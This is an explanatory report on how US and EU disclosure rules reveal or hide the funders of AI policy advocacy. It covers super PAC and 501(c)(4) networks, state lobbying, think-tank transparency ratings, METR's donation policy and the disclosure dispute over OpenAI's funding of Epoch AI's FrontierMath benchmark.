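Until May 2020, when the Treasury ended the requirement, 501(c)(4) groups also had to give the IRS their donors' names. The government argued that it could administer the tax code without the names, according to Inside Political Law's *Reporting Donors' Names to IRS No Longer Required for Certain Nonprofits* (2020). Arnold & Porter's *IRS Issues Final Regulations on Donor Reporting Requirements for Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2020) notes that the names were already confidential, so the change did not directly reduce what the public could see. Supporters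 of campaign finance disclosure had still opposed the change. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Donor Disclosure* (2018), they valued the filings as one of the few records of who gave money that ended up affecting campaigns.

Returns can also appear long after the gifts they cover. A group whose accounts follow the calendar year must file by 15 May of the next year but can get an automatic six-month extension, according to the IRS's *Annual exempt organization return*. A gift made in January 2026 might therefore not appear in a return until November 2027, when Congress could already have passed or dropped the bill that the gift helped the group lobby on.

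Private foundations disclose the most. Their tax returns list both their donors and their grantees, so money from a foundation such as Good Ventures is easier to trace than the same sum given through a donor-advised fund.

### Election spending

Super PACs report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) much faster than nonprofits file tax returns. According to the FEC's *2026 Quarterly reports*, the last reports before the election on 3 November were due on 22 October and covered money received up to 14 October. The next were due on 3 December, so voters could not learn from these reports who had given to a super PAC in the last 20 days of the campaign. PACs that file monthly had the same two deadlines. Spending can become public sooner, because a PAC that pays for advertisements for or against a candidate may have to report them within 24 or 48 hours.

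A 501(c)(4) can also buy such advertisements directly, and for years it could usually do so without naming its donors. In 2012 Crossroads GPS, a group affiliated with a Republican super PAC, reported spending more than $6 million on an Ohio Senate race and listed no donors. An FEC rule required it to name only people who had given money for the particular advertisement it was reporting, and donors seldom earmark gifts so precisely. According to the Congressional Research Service, the commissioners deadlocked in 2015 over a watchdog group's complaint, and the watchdog then sued the commission.

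In *Citizens for Responsibility & Ethics in Washington v. Federal Election Commission* (2020), the D.C. Circuit sided with the watchdog, struck down the rule, and held that groups that buy these advertisements must disclose donors who give more than $200. According to the FEC's summary of the ruling, this covers only contributions intended to influence elections, so a group may still argue that a donor was supporting its general work. It can also avoid the question by passing the money to a super PAC, an option the Congressional Research Service pointed out in 2018.

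The commission could not test such arguments in 2026. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026) reported in October that it was down to two members and could not enforce the law. The Senate was expected to restore the commission's quorum on 7 December, more than a month after the election, according to Greenwood's *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (2026).

### Witnesses at House hearings

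Experts from think tanks, evaluators and companies also testify before Congress. A House rule known as "Truth in Testimony" requires witnesses from outside government to submit a CV and a disclosure form, and the House must publish the form within a day of the hearing. On the House Science Committee's *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form*, witnesses state whom they represent and whether they have a fiduciary role in any organisation. The rule also requires them to list any federal grants, federal contracts and payments from foreign governments from the past 36 months that relate to the subject of the hearing.

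That list does not include private money. An analyst whose whole salary comes from Coefficient Giving, or whose think tank depends on a developer's money, can fill in the form completely without mentioning that funding.

Even for government money, what witnesses disclose depends on how they read the questions. Investigative Reporting Workshop's *Foreign influence* examined a May 2019 hearing on China's influence in Europe. Three of the four witnesses came from think tanks that had received money from European countries with an apparent interest in the subject, and two disclosed it. POGO's *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?* found that no Atlantic Council witness had listed a federal grant or contract, although the think tank's annual report named six US government offices as major donors. The witnesses may have judged that the money was unrelated to their topics, which the rule leaves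 them to decide.

Someone who testifies as an individual need not report an employer's funding. Jim Banks, who later hosted a Horizon fellow as a senator, tried to close this gap in 2021 as a House member. His proposal would have required every House witness employed by a think tank to list its foreign government donors, according to Axios' *First look* (2021). It would not have covered American donors. The proposal went to the Rules Committee and never reached a House vote.

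Some committees also ask about foreign agents. In 2021 the House Foreign Affairs Committee's form asked whether the witness was "an active registrant" under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. People who have broken the Act by failing to register can truthfully answer no. Responsible Statecraft describes an indictment in which prosecutors accused a Korea specialist of working as an unregistered foreign agent. She had testified three times and said each time that she was not a registered agent.

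### Foreign agents

The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 requires far more detail than the lobbying law. It applies to people who do political or public relations work in the United States at the request or direction of a foreign principal. They must register with the Justice Department, describe the arrangement, and report every six months on what they did and the money they received and spent. A foreign principal can be a government, a political party, a company, a foundation or a private person abroad.

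Foreign money alone does not make someone a foreign agent. An American think tank that accepts a grant from a European foundation and chooses its own topics would normally not have to register. It might have to if the foundation asked it to press Congress for a particular bill, though lawyers disagree about how slight a request is enough to require registration.

The Act exempts ordinary commerce, legal representation in court, and academic, scientific or religious work that is not political. Another exemption lets many lobbyists follow the lighter rules of the Lobbying Disclosure Act instead. According to the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House, an agent of a foreign commercial entity is exempt after registering under that law, but the stricter Act still covers lobbying for foreign governments and political parties. A lobbyist for a French AI company can therefore file the simpler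 reports, but a lobbyist for the French government cannot.

### The EU Transparency Register

The 2021 agreement behind the EU Transparency Register requires groups that want to influence EU policy but do not represent commercial interests to declare their total budget and main sources of funding. They must also name any contributor who gives more than €10,000 and more than 10 per cent of the budget. A philanthropy that paid a third of a Brussels think tank's costs would be named even if it never discussed a law with anyone, while in Washington the same philanthropy could stay out of the lobbying reports.

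The register also shows what companies say they spend on lobbying. Two watchdog groups used it to add up the spending of companies and trade bodies that each declared at least €1 million a year. The Brussels Times' *Large companies spent over €380 million on EU lobbying in 2025* (2026) puts their total at nearly €382 million, 50 per cent more than in 2020.

The main penalty is loss of access. A secretariat with staff from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission checks entries and handles complaints, and it can suspend a group from the register. It suspended MCC Brussels, a think tank linked to the Hungarian politician Viktor Orbán, according to The Brussels Times' *Orbán-linked Brussels think tank loses access to EU institutions*. Corporate Europe Observatory, one of the two watchdogs, had complained in 2025 that the think tank had disclosed neither its budget nor its funders. Four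 months into the investigation, MCC Brussels updated its entry to show a budget of €6.3 million. Corporate Europe Observatory says this made it the second-best-funded think tank in Brussels. MCC Brussels denies wrongdoing.

So the register does have a sanction, which in this case produced information that the public had lacked. But an outside group had to spot the gap, and until then a think tank of that size had operated without declaring its budget. EU auditors also found in 2024 that loopholes in the agreement let the institutions apply it differently, according to The Brussels Times' *EU funding to NGOs lacks transparency, says EU watchdog*.

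### One donor, four routes

Suppose an American investor wants stricter AI laws and has $1 million to give on 20 October 2026, two weeks before the midterm elections. The investor has four options, and they would be the same for someone who wanted weaker laws.

1. The investor recommends a grant from a donor-advised fund to a think tank, which publishes research and does not lobby.
2. The investor gives to a 501(c)(4). By the end of December it has spent $240,000 on its own registered lobbyists and $760,000 on airing advertisements that urge viewers to call their senators.
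3. The investor gives to a 501(c)(4), which passes the whole sum to a super PAC two days later.
4. The investor gives directly to the super PAC.

The table assumes that every nonprofit's accounts follow the calendar year, that the 501(c)(4) reports its lobbying under the Act's own definition, and that nobody discloses more than the law requires.

| Route | What a member of the public could find | Name attached to the money | When |
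|---|---|---|---|
| Donor-advised fund to think tank | A grant on the sponsoring charity's return, and perhaps an unnamed $1 million gift on the think tank's | The sponsoring charity | May to November 2027 |
| 501(c)(4) that lobbies | $240,000 of lobbying, with the issues and the lobbyists' names | The 501(c)(4) | 20 January 2027 |
| | A $1 million gift from "N/A" | None | May to November 2027 |
| 501(c)(4) to super PAC | A $1 million contribution to the super PAC | The 501(c)(4) | 3 December 2026 |
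| Directly to super PAC | A $1 million contribution to the super PAC | The investor | 3 December 2026 |

Even with the direct gift to the super PAC, the public learns the investor's name only a month after the vote. If the investor had paid by 14 October, the name would have come out 12 days before the vote. The gift to the think tank leaves the least public record. If the think tank raised more than $50 million that year, $1 million would fall below the 2 per cent cut-off, and its return might not list the gift even anonymously.

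The public would learn most about what the money bought from the lobbying report in the second route, but that report omits three quarters of the spending because advertisements don't count as lobbying under the Act. The report would have to name the investor only if the investor helped run the lobbying, and even then, the rule on active backers is written for organisations.

The third route carries some legal risk. Federal law forbids people to make political contributions in someone else's name, so an explicit instruction to pass on the $1 million could be illegal. A donor who only knows what the 501(c)(4) usually does with its money is much safer. To enforce the ban, the FEC would have to find out about the instruction and have enough members to act.

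Lobbying law therefore shows who was hired and roughly what they cost far better than it shows whose money paid them.

### Policy work that is not lobbying

AI policy groups do not have to report much of their work as lobbying. A think tank's paper counts as lobbying work only if its author meant it for use in contacts with officials. The Act also exempts testimony to a committee and written answers to an official's request for specific information. An evaluator who explains a model's dangers in writing at a senator's request may therefore influence a bill more than lobbyists do without having to report it.

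Direct briefings can also go undisclosed, because the 20 per cent test applies to each person separately. If ten analysts each spent 15 per cent of their time briefing Senate offices on an AI bill, they would do as much lobbying as one and a half full-time lobbyists, but their employer would not have to register. Companies can divide the work in the same way, although a developer with even one registered lobbyist must include the time all its other staff spend lobbying in its spending total.

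The Act treats congressional fellows as legislative officials rather than lobbyists, because its definition of an official includes anyone "functioning in the capacity of an employee" in a congressional office, whoever pays the salary. A lobbyist who calls a Horizon fellow about an AI bill is therefore making a lobbying contact, but the fellow can help draft the same bill without appearing in any lobbying report.

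## Which funders of AI campaigns stayed out of public view in 2026?

The two largest AI campaign networks in the 2026 midterms were led by Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, and Public First Action, which wants stronger safeguards. Leading the Future collected most of its known money in a super PAC, whose donors are public, and passed some to a 501(c)(4). Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), collected most of its money without naming the donors and passed some to super PACs. The public can therefore identify nearly everyone who paid for Leading the Future's election advertisements, but not the donors behind most of Public First's.

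According to Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026), AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, and these two networks account for about four fifths of that. The table compares both networks with Innovation Council Action, a newer group that promotes the Trump administration's AI policy. The election figures come from FEC filings collected in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026), *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) and *Public First* (2026). Donation figures for the Public First super PACs run to 30 September, and spending figures run to the start of December.

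| | Leading the Future | Public First | Innovation Council Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super PACs | Leading the Future, Think Big (for Democrats), American Mission (for Republicans), Building the Future (for data centres) | Public First, Jobs and Democracy (for Democrats), Defending Our Values (for Republicans) | None as of April, but one expected |
| 501(c)(4) | Build American AI | Public First Action | Innovation Council Action |
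| Total that the network says it has raised | Over $140m by April | Over $80m by June | Not public |
| Gifts to the super PACs from named donors | About $76m | At least $4.3m | – |
| Money from the 501(c)(4) to the super PACs | None | $24.3m | – |
| Spending for or against candidates | $37.6m | $26.4m | – |
| Known donors to the 501(c)(4) | Leading the Future, $5m | Anthropic, $40m | None |

Citation Needed gives a higher total of $80.8 million for Leading the Future's network. That figure seems to include $5 million twice, because the news site NOTUS reported that the lead super PAC had sent that amount to Think Big.

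Taylor Budowich, a longtime adviser to Donald Trump, leads Innovation Council Action. In April, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* described the group as newly established and said it did not disclose its funding. If the group sets up a super PAC, that committee's reports could list Innovation Council Action as the only donor.

### Leading the Future and Build American AI

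Four people gave almost all of Leading the Future's money. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. Transformer's *Leading the Future* (2026) lists one more donor, Perplex AI, which gave $100,000. Perplex AI is legally separate from the AI search company Perplexity, which holds government contracts and so is barred from spending on elections itself.

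The network has announced far more money than its filings show. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported the network's claim of more than $140 million, nearly twice the sum from named donors. The difference may consist of promises, or of gifts to Build American AI. Koltai's *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026) also gives a figure above the named-donor total, $125 million. But Koltai found that Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million by early November, and Stan reports that it ended the cycle with just over $20 million. Together, those amounts are consistent with the total from named donors.

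*Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, told staff he has no plans to give an expected second $25 million because the subject has become a distraction. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal Slack messages to describe the pressure from staff. Employees could press Brockman because they knew what he had given, which would be impossible with an unnamed donor.

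Four months earlier, OpenAI had tried to separate itself from the Brockmans' giving. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on 1 June, the company said that it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns and had no employee-funded PAC. It said that the Brockmans had supported Leading the Future in a "personal capacity", that OpenAI did not direct the group or have any visibility into its operations, and that no outside political group spoke for the company.

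The filings contain nothing that contradicts this. Still, the distinction doesn't much help a legislator who wants to know about conflicts of interest. Brockman co-founded OpenAI and helps run it, so he has an interest in the laws that Leading the Future wants, whichever account he pays from. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is in a similar position, having given $1 million of his own money to Public First's lead super PAC.

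Leading the Future is more secretive about where its money goes. In May the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, filed an FEC complaint against Think Big and American Mission, two super PACs in its network. The complaint accused them of putting over 90 per cent of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies with no public presence (Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*). By late October the network had sent more than $30 million through such companies, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The filings can therefore show who paid for an advertisement without showing who made it. The two super PACs deny wrongdoing. In October the FEC still had too few members to rule on the complaint.

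The network's late addition, Building the Future, left even less time for scrutiny. This super PAC began running advertisements in mid-October and spent $2.5 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Transformer's *Building the Future* (2026) shows no receipts up to 30 September. Citation Needed says the committee draws on the same core backers as the rest of the network, so voters could have guessed where the money came from.

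Build American AI is the part of the network with undisclosed donors. It runs issue campaigns, including a $10 million advertising drive for a federal law to override state AI rules. Leading the Future gave it $5 million in 2025, enough to cover half of the drive, and the donors of that money are public. Later transfers or other donors may have paid for the rest. Nathan Leamer, who runs the group, did not provide a list of donors when Transformer asked for one.

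Leamer has worked with undisclosed money before. He previously spoke on technology policy as head of the Digital First Project, which was not a separate legal entity, according to Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*. Leamer said it was part of American Resolve, another 501(c)(4). More than three quarters of American Resolve's spending in 2022 and 2023 went to Targeted Victory, the Republican consultancy where American Resolve's founder worked. Targeted Victory's co-founder, Zac Moffatt, is now one of the two people who run Leading the Future.

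Leamer responded that Transformer was itself funded by Open Philanthropy and other groups on "an ideological crusade to stop American leadership in AI". Transformer does have a tie to Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, but it publishes a list of its donors, so readers can take them into account, which they cannot do for Build American AI.

### Public First Action

Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First Action to counter Leading the Future. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. By 30 June the group had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given nothing more by then. In July, Anthropic (2026) announced a second gift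 of $20 million.

Even if the June total includes every named gift to the three super PACs, well over $50 million of it must therefore have come from people or organisations not named in any public document.

Anthropic made both of its gifts on the condition that the money be used for public education and policy work and not to influence the election of any candidate. If Public First Action has kept to this condition, all of the $24.3 million that it passed to its super PACs came from other donors. Outsiders cannot check this because the group's accounts do not show which donor's money went where.

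The condition also restrains the group less than it might seem to, because a donor who pays for a group's policy work frees other donors' money for elections. It would limit Public First Action only if the group wanted to spend more on elections than its other donors had given, and they had given more than twice what it passed to the super PACs. The condition does keep Anthropic's name out of the super PACs' reports, though in this case the public knows about the gifts because Anthropic announced them.

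Transformer criticised this arrangement in April, when unnamed donors had so far given at least $5.5 million. It found it ironic that a group whose top AI policy issue was "Accountability and Transparency" was hiding its own donors, and noted that Leading the Future named all the donors to its lead super PAC. Public First Action said its general policy was not to comment on donors. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher at Berkeley who had given $500,000 to the super PAC under his own name, said the structure "seems pretty standard".

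Cohen is right about common practice in Washington. Transformer conceded that many campaigns use a 501(c)(4) in this way, and that secrecy about AI models and secrecy about donors do different kinds of harm. But a common practice can still keep voters from knowing who is trying to persuade them. Public First Action would have a stronger case for anonymity if its donors had a particular reason to fear exposure, but it did not offer one. Many people with careers at stake gave openly to its super PACs, including employees of Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, whose president was funding the other side.

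Transformer published the criticism even though its main funder supports many groups that share Public First Action's concerns. This is some evidence of Transformer's independence.

The June Democratic primary for New York's 12th District was the most expensive contest between the networks. Leading the Future's side spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written a New York law on AI safety, and Public First's side spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. A voter who looked up Think Big, which paid for the attacks, could trace its money to Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans in two steps. Jobs and Democracy, which paid for the advertisements supporting Bores, got about three quarters of its money from Public First Action, and a voter could not trace that share any further.

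Even gifts from named donors could be disclosed too late for voters to consider them. Four Anthropic employees gave a total of $2.15 million to Public First's lead super PAC between 8 and 11 June, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. The super PAC sent $2 million on to Jobs and Democracy on 12 June. In mid-July, after Bores had lost, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) described the reports that covered these gifts.

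Few viewers would have had a reason to look up who funded the advertisements they saw. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video advertising campaigns and found that the Leading the Future and Public First networks often left AI out entirely. Leading the Future funded one advertisement that praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior" and another that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting MAGA. Public First's super PACs appealed to both parties in the same way. Voters can find Think Big's funders in an FEC filing, but the advertisement gives no hint that AI companies' investors care about the race.

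Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats the two networks as parts of one industry campaign. It estimates that AI companies and their leaders and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups before the midterms, including gifts from Anthropic and the Brockmans. Many supporters of Public First would reject that grouping because Anthropic is funding a campaign for rules that it would have to obey. But those rules would also bind its competitors, and Citation Needed mentions critics who suspect that Anthropic's proposals would help its business. Anthropic, like Andreessen and Horowitz, has a conflict of interest when it funds a campaign about AI law, whatever the law's merits.

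### The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition

OpenAI said in its June statement that advocacy groups should "be honest about whom they represent" and should not use astroturfing (presenting a sponsored campaign as a grassroots one). Two months earlier, several child safety groups had complained about a California campaign that OpenAI was funding.

The dispute grew out of a 2025 California bill, co-sponsored by the child advocacy group Common Sense Media, to protect children who use AI chatbots. Lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology groups opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. Common Sense then proposed a ballot measure to put similar rules to the voters, and OpenAI proposed a rival one.

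On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) named OpenAI in the headline of its announcement, so the company's support was public from the first day. OpenAI pledged $10 million to promote the measure.

OpenAI's role in the coalition was harder to see. Three OpenAI lawyers had formed the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition the day before the announcement, according to a blog post by the software company Mysterium VPN that retells a San Francisco Standard investigation. California's records did show the connection. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a state form that lists the owners of the OpenAI company involved, includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI" in the committee's name. An OpenAI representative signed the form on 22 January.

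After the ballot measure's backers put it on hold and turned to the state legislature, EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined child safety advocates in a letter urging OpenAI to withdraw it altogether. EPIC argued that the measure would limit families' ability to sue. At least seven families had already sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations among teenagers.

In March the coalition emailed child safety groups asking them to endorse a list of largely unobjectionable policy priorities. Neither the emails nor the marketing on the coalition's website mentioned OpenAI, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*. Some groups signed up without knowing who was behind the coalition, and at least two withdrew when they found out.

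On 1 April the Standard reported that OpenAI was the coalition's only funder. The leader of one nonprofit told the newspaper that discovering this was "a very grimy feeling". The leader stopped short of calling the emails lies, but said they were "pretty misleading".

OpenAI did not reply to Gizmodo's questions about its involvement. In its June statement, it condemned astroturfing in general but did not mention the coalition. The company's claim that it had given nothing to super PACs may well be accurate, because the coalition was a state committee formed around a ballot measure. But a reader of that statement would be unlikely to guess that OpenAI had funded a political committee.

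Anyone who searched California's records for the committee would have found its sponsor in its name, but the groups that received the emails saw a shorter name and had no particular reason to search for a longer one. Some journalists also seem to have missed OpenAI's role as funder. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence* records that NBC Bay Area described OpenAI as "joining forces with" the coalition, which makes OpenAI sound like a new member.

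The coalition was asking child safety groups to lend their names, and knowing who the sponsor was could change their answer. Some would not have wanted to help OpenAI, which had fought a children's safety bill a few months earlier. OpenAI could fairly say that it had announced its alliance with Common Sense two months before the emails went out, and that people who follow California technology policy would have made the connection. That defence would be more convincing if the emails had gone to technology lobbyists. Gizmodo also pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, heads another company that sells age verification, which the Act would have required.

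A single line in the email would have let each group decide for itself. Two groups withdrew, which suggests that the coalition would also have collected fewer signatures with that line included.

### Lobbying in the states

Safety groups have also campaigned in the states without fully disclosing their funding. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) covered two of them, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, in Nebraska, Utah and Tennessee. All three states have Republican legislatures, and in each, Republicans introduced bills that would require AI companies to publish safety plans.

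In Nebraska, the two groups hired the same law firm to lobby for them within days of each other in early January. A Republican introduced the bill on 15 January. By mid-March the groups had spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying there. The Examiner judged that sum small compared with the cost of a congressional race but substantial for a single state. In Utah, Encode gave $10,000 to the campaign of state representative Doug Fiefia, who introduced a similar bill a few days later.

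The Examiner emphasizes this order of events, but the order doesn't show that the money produced the bills, since a group that already knows a bill is coming will naturally hire lobbyists and support the bill's sponsor. The Secure AI Project said much of the interest came from elected officials who approached it.

Some of Encode's funding is public. Its founder, Sneha Revanur, said in 2023 that its money came mainly from the philanthropies of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and tax filings show later grants from Omidyar's network and other liberal funders. The Secure AI Project does not disclose its donors. Its leader, Nick Beckstead, worked at Open Philanthropy for seven years, and its policy director also came from there. The Examiner presents these careers as ties to Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main backer. They make a grant from Moskovitz or Open Philanthropy plausible but don't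 prove there was one, and only the Secure AI Project can confirm whether it received one.

The two groups are based in Washington and San Francisco, but their Tennessee campaign is called Tennesseans for AI Safety. The name, like that of the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, suggests that local people organised it. The Examiner does not report that anyone joined under a false impression, and both groups had registered their lobbyists with the state. Still, a Tennessean who saw only the campaign's name could not tell who had started it.

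The White House pressed Fiefia to drop his bill. He refused, attacked AI super PACs and "tech oligarch money" in his state Senate campaign, and won, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Voters could look up the $10,000 he had accepted from Encode, but not who was paying the Secure AI Project to lobby for his bill.

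## What do think tanks and AI safety groups choose to disclose or refuse?

US law lets most charities keep their donors' names off their public tax returns, so readers rely largely on a think tank's website to find out who paid for its AI papers. Two projects have scored think tanks on how openly they disclose their funding, and their criteria also suit the newer groups that test AI models or report on the companies that build them.

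### Scoring think tanks

Transparify rates think tanks' financial transparency from zero to five stars. According to its *How We Rate Think Tanks' Financial Transparency*, a five-star website shows who gave money, how much each donor gave and which projects the money paid for. A think tank with no up-to-date funding information gets no stars. Two raters search each website without knowing each other's verdict, and an adjudicator settles disagreements.

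A think tank can earn Transparify's top rating of five stars while keeping up to 15 per cent of its funding anonymous, according to the criteria in *How Transparent are Think Tanks about Who Funds Them 2015* (2015). At a think tank with a budget of $20 million, that would be $3 million, enough to pay for a whole AI programme. Transparify's *What is think tank transparency?* encourages think tanks to go further and declare that they will refuse major gifts from anonymous donors.

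In 2016, Transparify rated the financial transparency of 200 think tanks in 47 countries and gave four stars to Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, according to Chatham House's *Financial transparency ranking*. Most of today's AI policy groups did not exist then.

The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that argues for a less military foreign policy, launched the Think Tank Funding Tracker in 2025. Its researchers score each think tank's openness using five yes-or-no questions, according to the tracker's description of its method. In the latest results, about 40 per cent of 75 American foreign policy think tanks name no donors, according to the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026). An earlier count found 18 of 50, or 36 per cent, according to On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure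 problem?*, written by a co-author of the study. The larger sample may explain the difference. In the earlier count, the biggest group disclosed only in part, for example by leaving out amounts or publishing donor lists irregularly.

The Think Tank Funding Tracker also adds up money from foreign governments, the US government and Pentagon contractors. It covers RAND and the Center for a New American Security, which both advise on AI and receive grants from Coefficient Giving. According to the Tracker, RAND has taken at least $18.5 million from foreign governments since 2019, and the Center took $1.42 million from Pentagon contractors in 2024. Their Coefficient grants fall outside these categories. A gift from an AI developer would also fall outside them, unless the developer counted as a Pentagon contractor, as IBM and Palantir do.

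Such totals make think tanks that disclose their donors look worse than those that don't. The Atlantic Council received more from Pentagon contractors than any other think tank that publishes its donors. The American Enterprise Institute doesn't publish its donors, so the Tracker can't count their contributions. The Quincy Institute suggested that such funding might explain why so many think tanks backed the American attack on Iran in February 2026. Its data can't settle the question, because three of the supporters it singles out disclose no donors, and the institute itself has strong views about the war.

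The public can also know about a grant without knowing how its recipient is influencing policy. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND staff had helped draft parts of President Biden's executive order on AI, including a requirement that developers report to the government on their most powerful models. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, for work on AI and biosecurity. Open Philanthropy had listed the grants on its website, but few people outside the government and RAND knew that RAND was helping to write the order. RAND maintained that donors do not determine its advice, and the White House may well have wanted the reporting requirement anyway. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

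### METR and gifts from developers' staff

Evaluators have a more direct conflict-of-interest problem than think tanks because they judge particular companies. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and has never accepted funding from an AI company. It has tightened its rule on gifts from those companies' employees.

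METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote in a fundraising post that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI labs. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, she gave this as an example of METR's conflicting incentives. The policy excluded senior decision-makers and required lab employees' gifts to make up less than half of METR's funding. In March 2026 METR told Transformer that it took no money from AI companies, their executives or "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions". It added that in practice it had been much stricter and had turned down donations to protect its "actual and perceived" impartiality.

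The current rule has no such exceptions. METR's *Why donate?* rules out gifts "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The phrase "at the direction of" covers gifts that employees make through donor-advised funds. METR forgoes more donations under the stricter rule now that Anthropic's share sale has given many employees money to donate.

The literal wording of METR's rule against donations from AI developers' employees does not cover people who left a developer last year, or investors who never worked at one. METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund of Jaan Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor, for recommending grants to it. So METR would have to refuse $1,000 from a junior Anthropic engineer but may accept a far larger sum that came from Tallinn.

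METR names many of its funders but not how much each one gave, so it would fall short of Transparify's five-star description. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists funding among the information METR sorts into six levels of confidentiality, from public to known only to a few staff. METR also acknowledges that developers give it "significant free tokens" (the units in which they charge for using their models), which it uses for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. If a developer stopped providing them, METR would have to pay for its use of that developer's models, and it doesn't publish how much that would cost.

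When METR cannot remove a conflict of interest, it promises to disclose the conflict in the assessment itself, where people who rely on its judgement can see it even if they never visit its funding page.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that researches trends in AI, takes money from AI developers, and it learned publicly how much it needed to disclose about that funding.

In November 2024 Epoch announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. The best models at the time solved less than 2 per cent of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 per cent. A revised version of Epoch's paper appeared the same day with a line thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark".

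*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, complained that Epoch had not told the people who wrote the FrontierMath problems about OpenAI's funding. Fortune identified the post's author as an Epoch contractor. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed, and according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, the post alleged that they still did not know about the funding after OpenAI's announcement. Epoch had made them sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to email each other about the problems, in case the answers leaked, while OpenAI had most of the answers.

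Epoch AI then published the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. According to Epoch, OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark, owned them, and could see both the questions and the solutions. The exception was a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would get only the questions, so that Epoch could run an independent test. Epoch was still finalising this set a month after OpenAI had publicised its score.

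Epoch's accounts of why it had kept quiet differ slightly. Tamay Besiroglu, its associate director, first wrote that the contract "specifically prevented" Epoch from disclosing the source of the funding and OpenAI's access. Epoch later said that it had needed OpenAI's permission to name the company in public, which it received only shortly before the o3 announcement. But it acknowledged that it had been free to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and that it told only some of them. Besiroglu called this a mistake and said that Epoch should have made openness towards contributors a non-negotiable condition.

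OpenAI's access mattered at least as much as its money. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Several people who replied to the post pointed out that a developer can benefit without training on them, by testing many experimental versions of a model on the problems and keeping the changes that raise the score. Over time the model gets better at this kind of problem, and the score becomes a less reliable sign of how it would do on unfamiliar ones. Rival developers could not use FrontierMath this way because they did not have the answers.

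No evidence emerged that OpenAI had broken its promise. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the o3 score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. One commenter, in one of the harsher replies on LessWrong, accepted the funding and the access and objected only to the concealment. Epoch's promises fit that complaint. It said it would tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and publish both without being asked.

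### Epoch's list of funders

Epoch AI's *Funders* is now among the more detailed disclosures in the field. It lists donations of $70,000 or more, nearly all with dates and amounts. Epoch names Tallinn and two other people who gave through donor-advised funds, although the law would have let it withhold their names.

Donations to Epoch with stated amounts total about $50 million since 2022. Coefficient Giving supplied about 96 per cent of that, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch depends far more visibly on this philanthropy, which has strong views about AI risk, than on OpenAI, whose influence worried critics of FrontierMath.

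It is harder to tell how much Epoch depends on developers, because it lists its contracts with Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic by year and subject but doesn't give prices. The list shows that OpenAI is a repeat customer and includes a 2026 audit of FrontierMath data for the company. Epoch may also leave out engagements worth less than $30,000.

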